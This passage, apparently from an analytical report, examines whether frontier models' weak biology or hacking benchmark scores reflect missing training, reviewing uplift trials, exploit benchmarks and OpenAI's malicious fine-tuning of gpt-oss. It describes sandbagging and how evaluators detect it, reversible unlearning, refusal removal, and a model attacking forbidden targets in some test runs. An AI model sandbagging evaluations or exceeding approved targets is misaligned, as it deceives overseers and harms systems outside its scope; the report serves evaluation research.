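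The biologists averaged 33% on fragment design, 20% on the robot task and 22% on the screening task. Every model that attempted a task beat the median expert on it. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on fragment design, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the robot task. Models did less well on the screening task. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the creativity it requires, because it has no published method, while the other two tasks have plenty of published documentation. Refusals may also have contributed, since Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused the screening task every time, so they have no score on it.

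All three tasks involved programming, and SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that the experts fell behind most consistently in coding. Some of the models' lead therefore comes from their skill in Python. This makes ABC-Bench useful for testing a developer's explanation, because a model trained mainly on code should do better on it, relative to its rivals, than on the Virology Capabilities Test. GPT-5.5 showed the reverse pattern, with the highest score on the virology test but not on any ABC-Bench task. SecureBio saw strong biological reasoning alongside simple mistakes such as badly indented code.

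Newer models can do longer pieces of this work. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt published biological AI tools from the papers describing them and recovered 82% of the original performance on average. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents can increasingly run some biological design workflows on their own, which gives a wider range of people access to specialised tools. OpenAI treated its coding models GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" capability in biology.

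Models can also do laboratory work by writing code for a robot. Liu and colleagues had o4-mini-high, a 2025 OpenAI model, write the code for a real one while a human assistant supplied photographs of the equipment and passed back error messages. All three attempts assembled the DNA correctly. The same model, with no difference in training, had succeeded less often in simulation, probably because it didn't always check its own code there, whereas the assistant kept returning errors until the code ran.

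Refusals can affect these scores even more. The release version of GPT-5.6 Sol refused the screening task outright, while a *helpful-only* version, which was not trained to refuse, got the highest score SecureBio had recorded. It used a known approach that would be inconvenient in practice.

### Novices in the laboratory

Language models can't do physical laboratory work, so researchers test how much they help with it by giving them to people with little laboratory experience. The largest public trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off. The participants worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks modelled the laboratory work involved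 in producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the work, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

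The trial was less informative than its size suggests because so few people finished. Experts and forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

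Many people took the result as evidence that hands-on skill was the main barrier. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that participants had also made mistakes in choosing DNA fragments for one task. They had to make this choice before starting the physical work, and could do it entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the correct ones. But many had ordered several fragments, and the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong assembly method.

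That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did, compared with 21% of all 56 people. Those who chose the right materials may also have been more careful at the bench, so 41% could overstate how well the others would have done with the same materials. But much of what looked like poor bench skills was the result of bad advice on a computer task. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger benefit, even if the models' knowledge of handling cells had not improved.

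AI already helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on problems such as virology troubleshooting and DNA design, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). That review of the trials concludes that AI so far helps mainly with digital tasks, and that physical skill remains a substantial barrier.

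The UK's AI Security Institute has reported more worrying results. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. In the institute's internal studies, novices with AI also succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. These findings conflict less with the Hong trial than they appear to, because writing a workable plan is much easier than carrying out every step of it. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects.

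Connecting a model directly to laboratory equipment removes the novice from the process, but physical experiments remain difficult. DeepTech describes a benchmark, AI Scientists' Last Exam, in which seven models ran 4,079 real chemistry experiments in automated laboratories. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 on optimising recipes in simulation and 16.46 on real equipment. In 20 runs, the equipment began dispensing slightly wrong amounts partway through, and the models got back on target in only 12. The experiments used simple solutions that give quick results, so work with living cells would probably be harder.

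A weakness this widespread can't explain why one model scores lower than its rivals. But if only some developers train on data from real experiments, the lack of such data could reasonably explain another developer's poor results in physical work. Periodic Labs, founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, is using automated laboratories to collect data missing from the published literature, including failed experiments, and plans to use it to improve its models.

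### Relative weakness and absolute skill

To show that a model is unusually weak in biology, a developer has to compare it with many others. SecureBio publishes a dashboard with more than a dozen measures for models from nine companies. It includes a Bio Capabilities Index that uses the same method as Epoch's general index, so a reviewer can look for a model that ranks clearly lower on the biology index than on the general one. SecureBio identifies no such model in its announcement or in its assessments of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both ranked at or near the top on the written tests. This is only weak evidence that such gaps are rare, since a smaller or more specialised model would be more likely to have one.

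An aggregate index can also miss a gap in one part of the skill. A code-heavy model's good results on design tasks could offset poor results on rare knowledge and leave it with an ordinary rank. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult questions thought to matter for real-world risk. Averaging over all the questions would therefore understate a gap on the difficult ones.

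A model with a real gap in biology may still be very capable, because the best models are now far ahead of the expert average. Suppose a code-heavy model has the same general ability as GPT-5.6 Sol but a biology gap of 0.5 in log-odds, the top of the rough estimate for what a focus on code could produce. It would score about 42% on the Virology Capabilities Test instead of 54%. With a gap of 0.7, as large as GLM-5.2's apparent deficit in hacking on the public tests, it would score about 37%. In SecureBio's original comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, which beat 81% of the virologists.

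The gap would have to be about 1.4, nearly three times the top of that estimate, to bring the model down to the experts' average of 22.1%. The comparison isn't exact, because the virologists answered only questions in their own specialities. The Hong trial also shows that beating them on a written test doesn't by itself make a model dangerous. But whether a model needs strong safeguards depends on how much it can help someone do. A developer could be right that training made its model worse at biology than its rivals, and the model could still be above the company's own danger threshold.

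## Offensive security: a by-product of coding skill or a separately trained one

A coding model can lack laboratory know-how because little of its training resembles laboratory work. Hacking, however, uses the same command lines, programming languages and debugging tools that a coding agent practises with. If a developer says its excellent coding model hacks badly because it was never trained to hack, a reviewer has to ask whether the model needed separate training to hack well.

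One view is that AI models gain hacking ability as a by-product of getting better at coding, reasoning and long tasks, whether or not the developer wants it. The rival view is that hacking ability comes mostly from dedicated training, so a developer who leaves that training out can end up with a model that programs well but hacks poorly.

"Hacking" covers at least three skills. *Vulnerability discovery* means finding a flaw in software, and *exploit development* means turning a flaw into an attack that works. A real intrusion also takes persistence, because the attacker has to carry out many steps across a network and recover when one fails. Models are often better at some of these skills than others. When it released GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the model seemed better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks.

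### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, because it was so good at attacking software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla then fixed, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got partway in another 29 attempts.

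A second test covered about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Anthropic graded the worst crash each model could cause on five tiers, from a basic crash to complete control of the program. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes on the two lowest tiers, at least twice as many as Opus 4.6. It also produced ten on the top tier, while Opus 4.6 never got past the third.

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the same improvements make the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. This is plausible, because fixing a flaw properly requires understanding how someone could trigger it, and Mehta's experiments showed that practice on coding tasks can teach a model to test its work and finish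 long jobs.

However, the sentence would be true if Anthropic had kept every security task out of training, and it could also be true if the model's coding practice included plenty of security bugs to find and fix, so long as nobody set out to teach it to write exploits. Ordinary collections of coding tasks, such as Terminal-Bench, do contain some security work. Anthropic's staff know what went into the model, but the company also has a reason to prefer this account, since saying that a dangerous skill emerged is more comfortable than saying that the company trained for it.

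The rival explanation is that Anthropic trained the model on hacking during reinforcement learning, and that this produced most of the jump. The gains were enormous on hacking, substantial on software engineering and smaller in most other subjects. A bigger pretraining run tends to improve everything a little, so a much larger gain in one subject suggests practice in that subject. Hacking also suits reinforcement learning. A program can grade the attempts, there is a huge supply of free software to practise on, and a company that trains coding agents already has the isolated environments needed. Anthropic also had suitable tasks from its own safety tests. But all of this is inference from outside the company.

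Carlini and colleagues confirm one part of that argument. Automatic tools recognise the kind of flaw the team looked for so reliably that all 112 bugs Opus 4.6 reported to Firefox were real. Developers want graders this reliable in RL environments. This makes the training easy to do, but it doesn't show that Anthropic did it.

### How much a spike in the scores can prove

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking scores (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The benchmarks behind these estimates mostly measure exploit development.

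The evidence on discovery is much less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded among 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a widely used library that AI scanners had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at discovery, and that Mythos Preview's advantages there are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

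So the spike is mainly in exploit development. Dedicated practice could produce it, but so could a general gain in reliability, because an exploit usually fails if any one step fails. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 1% of its attempts, since $0.8^{20} \approx 0.01$. At 95% per step, it will complete about 36%. Steady progress on single steps would therefore look like a new skill on a test of whole exploits. Epoch AI's index corrects for some of this effect by fitting a separate slope to each benchmark.

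The seven-month lead is also measured only against the usual trend in hacking. If Mythos Preview was months ahead of the trend in general ability too, some of its lead in hacking is not specific to hacking.

GPT-5.5's results give the by-product view a little more support. According to gentic.news, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and warned that hacking skills were emerging from general gains in AI. Two general models from different companies reached about the same level within weeks of each other. This would be expected if the skill comes with general progress, but also if both companies had recently begun to train for it, and OpenAI had said in February that it had.

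Anthropic's denial is first-hand, and the spike is weak evidence against it. The denial probably rules out a deliberate programme to teach exploit development, but we still don't know how much security work the model's training included incidentally.

### What direct training added at OpenAI

OpenAI has disclosed that it trained several of its models for security work, which allows a more direct comparison. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work* reports the company's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first it had trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities. This implies that its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had no such training.

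OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports nearly the same results for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex on specific tests. They matched on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. On CVE-Bench, where the model attacks web applications without seeing their code, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance.

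The training may have done little for these particular tests, or the older model may already have been near the highest level they can measure. Either way, a coding model reached 87% on attacks against real web applications without direct training in finding vulnerabilities, which is better evidence for the by-product view than anything in the argument over Mythos Preview. The main qualification is that OpenAI's claim covers only *identifying* vulnerabilities, so the older model could have had other security practice.

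GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. It was also the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its main hacking tests, while GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. OpenAI chose the rating as a precaution and, as IT Brief UK also reports, had no definitive evidence that the model could automate attacks.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in biology too. Its biology scores were close to those of GPT-5.2-Codex, which had the best result of the models compared on a set of virology questions. These results are weak evidence about narrow coding models, because OpenAI describes GPT-5.3-Codex as combining coding skill with the professional knowledge of its general model, GPT-5.2.

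Later in 2026, OpenAI began releasing security versions of its general models. Comparing a security version with its general model is cleaner because the two share a base. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber on three tests. In CyberGym, a model has to reproduce crashes from descriptions of old vulnerabilities, and in ExploitGym, it has to produce working attacks. SEC-bench Pro is another set of security tasks.

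For scale, the table compares these figures with the improvement from one general model to the next. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor and reported the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. CyScenarioBench has long attack scenarios, and the evasion tasks are short. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

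| Models compared | Test | Earlier or base model | Later or security model | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber | CyberGym | 81.8% | 85.6% | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber | ExploitGym | 26.0% | 39.5% | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber | SEC-bench Pro | 63.1% | 69.8% | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | FrontierCyber | 15% | 38% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 1.4 |
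| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Evasion tasks | 51% | 52% | 0.0 |

Security training added between 0.3 and 0.6, with the largest gain in exploit development. Moving to a new general model added at least twice as much on the two harder tests. The comparison is rough, because the tests differ and a steep test exaggerates any gain. GPT-6 Astra may also have had security training, since OpenAI had been training models to find vulnerabilities since February and probably continued.

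The evasion row is an exception. Astra was far better than its predecessor at long scenarios but no better at avoiding detection, so general progress doesn't improve every part of offensive security skill together. An excellent coding model could genuinely have a weakness that large.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports mixed results for the next security model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it came from. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym, and was better at finding unknown flaws and judging their severity. It did worse on a test that rewards good vulnerability reports. OpenAI attributes this to the model sometimes writing shorter reports. It also did worse on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns, though the difference shrank when OpenAI allowed 600.

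The biggest change was in how often the model refused. On a set of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. Removing the outer safeguards around Sol raised its rate only to 2.0%, because the refusals came from the model itself. Sol's lead on ExploitBench shows that it had plenty of skill, so these completion rates should not be read as a huge skill gap.

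OpenAI found that GPT-5.6-Cyber had improved on some of the tasks it had trained for directly, but not enough to reach "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's framework. GPT-6 Astra, a general model, reached that level the following month. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra defines "Critical" as meaning that the model, given suitable tools and access, can discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction.

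GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra, followed in November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes training it to find exploitable flaws, confirm that they are real, and keep to the targets a researcher has approved. OpenAI says it beats Astra on most hacking tasks. But Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that the two were broadly comparable in Irregular's tests, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. Neither could break into fully hardened targets.

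Some of the extra training had gone into restraint. In a test that surrounds the model's assigned target with easy but forbidden ones, GPT-6 Cyber went after a forbidden target in 0.07% of runs and GPT-5.6-Cyber in 5.51%. So even when a developer says it gave a model dedicated security training, a reviewer can't tell from that how much of the training was meant to make the model a better attacker.

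### Sustaining a long attack

AISI tests persistence with a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

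General models have kept improving at this. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished in 7 of 10 attempts, up from 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the model had one try at each, its chance of finishing would be $q^{32}$, where $q$ is its chance of getting a step right. Under those assumptions, the improvement corresponds to $q$ rising from 95.1% to 98.9%. Real steps differ in difficulty, models can retry, and ten attempts is a small sample. But a model could plausibly go from usually failing to usually succeeding by making fewer slips, without learning anything new about security.

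Conversely, a model could know a good deal about hacking and still fail because it loses track of a long task. This possibility matters more for a developer's excuse. In its mid-2026 comparison of open-weight models, UK AISI tested each model on 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then on the simulated network, with up to 100 million. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

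GLM-5.2 had a milder version of the same problem. It matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks. In the network attack, it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and stayed level with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. A model with weak security skills should have struggled on the short tasks too, so poor long-task ability seems the likelier cause. GLM-5.2's poor result on PortBench also supports this explanation. UK AISI leaves the question open, though, and treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few such networks.

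Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that the model did best on short, well-defined tasks. Nearly every model does, so this result means little on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, averaged 94% and 85% on two of Irregular's three groups of short tasks, and 27% on the long scenarios. A reviewer needs to know whether a model's scores drop more on long tasks than those of other models that do about as well on short ones. UK AISI's comparison shows a larger drop for DeepSeek V4 Pro and, less clearly, for GLM-5.2.

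A model can also fail on parts of a test that fall outside its main subject. Another AISI simulation, "Cooling Tower", is about attacking industrial control systems. AISI notes that the first version of Mythos Preview failed it by getting stuck in the parts that involve ordinary IT, so the failure doesn't show a weakness in industrial systems. The newer version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

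By December 2026, the best general models could solve much harder tests than these. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one such test, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models, with their safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

### What each view implies for a claimed gap

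If hacking skill is a by-product of coding skill, a developer with a very good coding model should expect it to be good at hacking too. A lack of hacking tasks in training would then be a poor explanation for a low hacking score, even if the training records confirmed it. Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills, and that model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. A reviewer who sees a low score should suspect that the model's coding scores are inflated, that it handles long tasks badly, or that it refused the hacking tasks.

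If hacking mostly needs separate practice, the developer's explanation is easier to believe. It is also less reassuring, because someone can supply that practice later. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, the month after GPT-5.5 appeared. Its gain of 0.6 on ExploitGym is about as large as GLM-5.2's apparent hacking deficit of 0.4 to 0.7. Outsiders don't have OpenAI's resources, and gains on different tests aren't strictly comparable, but it seems a capable team could train away a deficit of that size. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer decide who gets to try.

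The OpenAI results suggest that offensive security skill is mostly a by-product of coding skill, and that direct training adds a moderate amount, mainly in exploit development. A believable claim that a strong coding model is weak at hacking would therefore concern a particular part of hacking. Opus 4.6 is a possible example, since it was strong at programming and good at finding flaws, but its success rate at developing exploits unaided was close to zero in Anthropic's tests. Earlier models could rarely do this either, so the weakness hardly set Opus 4.6 apart from rivals, and Mythos Preview no longer had it two months later.

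Weakness across discovery, exploits and long attacks would be the hardest to attribute to missing practice, because coding work exercises much of what all three require. If the model is weak only in long attacks, the reviewer should check how it does on equally long programming jobs. Poor results there would suggest weak persistence. If it completes those jobs reliably and stalls only on security work, the developer's explanation becomes much more likely.

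## Telling a missing skill from other causes of a low score

A model that never learned to hack can get the same score as one that refuses to. Premise 3 is that no other cause explains the low score as well as training does, but at least five others could. The model may refuse the questions. The developer may have deliberately removed the relevant data or knowledge. The testers may have used weak elicitation. The model may be deliberately underperforming, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Or it may be weaker than its rivals at everything, even if its general scores don't show this.

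### What each cause predicts

A reviewer can separate most of these causes by changing one thing at a time. They can test a helpful-only version, raise the token budget, test the *base model* (the weights after pretraining but before any post-training), or briefly train the model further in the subject. The table shows how the score should change in each case, based on how each cause works. A real model's low score can have several causes at once.

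| Cause of the low score | Helpful-only version | Larger token budget | Base model | Short further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the skill | Still low | Little change | Low | Slow gains, and only with new material |
| Refusal | Jumps | Little change | Has the knowledge | Jumps once training rewards compliance |
| Developer filtered the pretraining data | Still low | Little change | Low | Slow gains, and only with new material |
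| Developer removed knowledge after pretraining | Still low | Little change | Better than the finished model | Often returns quickly |
| Weak elicitation | Still low in the same setup | Rises | Has the knowledge | Rises quickly |
| Sandbagging | May stay low | Little or erratic change | Probably better than the finished model | Jumps if training includes correct answers |
| General lag | Still low | Rises about as much as on other tests | Low in most subjects | Modest gains, as in other subjects |

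Refusal is the easiest cause to check. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) scores knowledge and willingness separately, then multiplies them to estimate what a model would do for someone with bad intentions. A model that knows the answers to 70% of the questions but complies with 10% of harmful requests has an effective capability of 7%. If someone trains the refusals away and compliance rises to 90%, the figure becomes 63%, although the model's knowledge hasn't changed. In tests on two families of open-weight models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the difference between the versions with and without safeguards grew with model size.

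To measure knowledge without interference from refusals, Dombrowski and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as the first token of its reply, and counted the most probable letter as its answer. This gives a usable answer even when the model would most likely refuse. The method also works on base models, which often can't follow instructions well enough to take an ordinary test. But it works only for multiple-choice questions. A base model can't plan and carry out an attack on a network, so its score is little evidence of skill at long tasks.

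Deliberate removal has two rows because the timing changes the prediction. If the developer filtered out the relevant text before pretraining, the base model never saw it, and the result is hard to tell from ordinary neglect. If the developer tried to make a trained model forget (*unlearning*), the knowledge may still be in the weights. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning restored skills that developers thought they had removed. A developer who says "we took the dangerous biology out" could mean either, and only the filtered model is likely to stay weak when an outsider trains it further.

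Sandbagging is harder to detect. A helpful-only version has learned to comply with requests, but it could still accept every task and do some of them badly on purpose. Giving it more tokens wouldn't help if it isn't trying. The base model is a better check, because pretraining alone gives a model little practice at recognising a safety test and little reason to fail one. Further training also helps, but reinforcement learning may not work if the model deliberately fails every attempt, because there is then no success to reward. Training on worked answers avoids this problem.

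The four tests do little to identify a general lag, because a model that trails its rivals everywhere will behave like a model with a missing skill in each subject a reviewer checks. Reviewers need a sound general score to tell the two apart, but contaminated general tests can inflate that score.

### Why a short round of training is so informative

Refusal, unlearning and weak elicitation all leave the skill at least partly in the weights, and a small change can be enough to bring it out. In one experiment, Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned models on only 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. That is too few to teach microbiology, so if a model then answers new microbiology questions competently, it must have learned the subject in earlier training.

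Reinforcement learning alone can't supply a missing skill, because the model learns nothing when every attempt fails. The developer has to train the model on new material, such as papers, worked examples or easier tasks that lead up to the hard ones. This takes more data and training than removing a refusal.

Even a short training run can teach a model some skill, so a moderate gain could mean that the model recovered a skill it already had or that it learned a new one. One way to check is to train on half of a subject and test on the other half, since the model can't have learned the untrained facts from that run. But practice on trivia also improves recall of other facts, so a quick recovery doesn't prove that anyone had hidden the knowledge. Whether anyone hid it hardly matters for a safety decision if the knowledge is easy to bring out either way.

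A second check is to give the same training to a model of similar general ability. If both models gain five points, the training probably taught them something. If one gains thirty points and the other gains five, the first almost certainly had the skill before the training.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the fullest public version of this experiment in August 2025, before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used what they called *malicious fine-tuning* to try to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had skilled staff, good training software and more than a million dollars' worth of computing.

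Researchers first added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, which brought the model's refusal rate close to zero. With a little tuning, the model kept its scores on ordinary tests such as GPQA. They then trained it further on biology with access to a web browser. The released model had scored zero on a set of long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, not because of a gap in its training data. The fine-tuned model passed the experts' baseline of about 20%.

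The same model also seems to lack a skill. It rarely refused questions about finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, yet it was further below the experts on these than on anything else. Wallace and colleagues built extra training data for this task, and the model still fell short of the experts. The model therefore shows both patterns from the table, with one score that jumped when the refusals stopped and another that stayed low despite targeted training.

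The model's hacking hardly improved. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. After training on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, the model did slightly better on professional-level ones, but the gain was within the margin of error. It still failed every simulated network unless the testers gave it hints. Other methods, including training on a stronger model's successful attempts, added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at a challenge to have a 75% chance of solving it.

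Wallace and colleagues attribute the failures to general weaknesses, though a reviewer might take this result as proof that gpt-oss lacked security knowledge. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early, all of which would hurt it on any long task. It had already had a lot of general training for such tasks, so the researchers weren't surprised that a little more practice on hacking made no difference. The low hacking score therefore fits the "general lag" row better than the "never learned" row, even though further training failed to raise it.

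The study also directly tests premise 2. OpenAI had cut several of gpt-oss's biology datasets by about half, but had not done this for o4-mini, a model with similar general scores. After the same training to remove refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology. The models differ in other ways, and halving some data is much milder than removing it. Still, the result is some evidence against a developer's claim that its model lacks biology skill if the only support is that it used less biology data than usual.

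The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests, and o3 was itself below the "High" threshold. On four outside tests from SecureBio, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached "High" in either area. METR (2025), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the fine-tuning method but gave no opinion on whether OpenAI should release the weights.

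The study estimates the most a well-funded attacker could have done quickly in 2025 with the data OpenAI had collected. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also acknowledge that further pretraining on the documents that had been filtered out might achieve more than reinforcement learning did. Newer models may also gain more from training, since they are less likely to lose track of a long task. For example, GPT-5.5-Cyber gained far more on ExploitGym from its security training than gpt-oss gained on any hacking test.

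### How long a gap lasts

Even if a gap passes all these tests, the finding applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Developers keep training a model after release, and the next round may cover the missing subject or improve a general habit that the subject depends on.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and announced its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports the company's account that the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities rose steadily as Moonshot scaled up post-training. Moonshot traced this to security content in its general mid-training data and to security tasks among its RL environments. A safety argument based on K3's weakness in this skill in July would have been out of date within about three months.

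*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed security-related data from the training corpus and RL environments to avoid releasing weights that would push hacking ability past the existing frontier. It kept the general coding tasks. On an internal test of developing exploits for recent flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the released version solved 81.0% of tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that data.

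The removal lowered the score by 0.8 in log-odds, but that may be a difference of only two tasks, because both percentages fit a test of just 21 tasks, with 19 solved before the removal and 17 after. Maier reports that the successor is still much better at this than K3 was, and infers that the two models share the same base. If they do, the removal left intact whatever K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining. On this evidence, deliberate removal late in training produces a modest gap in a strong coding model. A developer who reports a large gap would have to show that it filtered much earlier or much more thoroughly.

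### Kimi K3's hacking scores

The original K3 is the best public case for testing premise 3, because its general scores were close to the frontier and its hacking scores were far below it. The UK and US government institutes tested it a week after launch, and it scored 32% on ExploitBench in their joint assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average for the leading US models as 76.2%. K3 achieved full code execution, the most serious outcome, on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading US models achieved it on an average of 20. On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the US models reached step 28.5.

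These differences are too large to be due to chance. If the tasks were independent, a model that could reach full code execution 7% of the time would score zero out of 41 about one time in twenty, but a model that could do it half the time would practically never score zero.

How much of this is a domain gap depends on K3's general ability. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, compares the model with its rivals on dozens of general tests. The table uses five that cover science and software: GPQA Diamond, SciCode, DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and ProgramBench. The figures are differences in log-odds, calculated from the published scores. GPT-5.6 Sol represents the leading US models on the general tests, and GPT-5.5's ExploitBench score comes from CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2.

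| K3 compared with | Five general tests | ExploitBench | Apparent hacking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US models | 0.06 behind | 1.91 behind | 1.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 ahead | 0.37 behind | 0.55 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.54 ahead | 0.39 ahead | 0.15 |

K3's gap is very large against the leading US models, several times what a focus on code seems able to produce. It is moderate against GPT-5.5, released in April, and almost disappears against another Chinese open-weight model. The gap varies partly because the institutes compared K3 with the US models that were best at hacking, and any ordinary model will look weak beside models chosen for their strength in the skill being tested.

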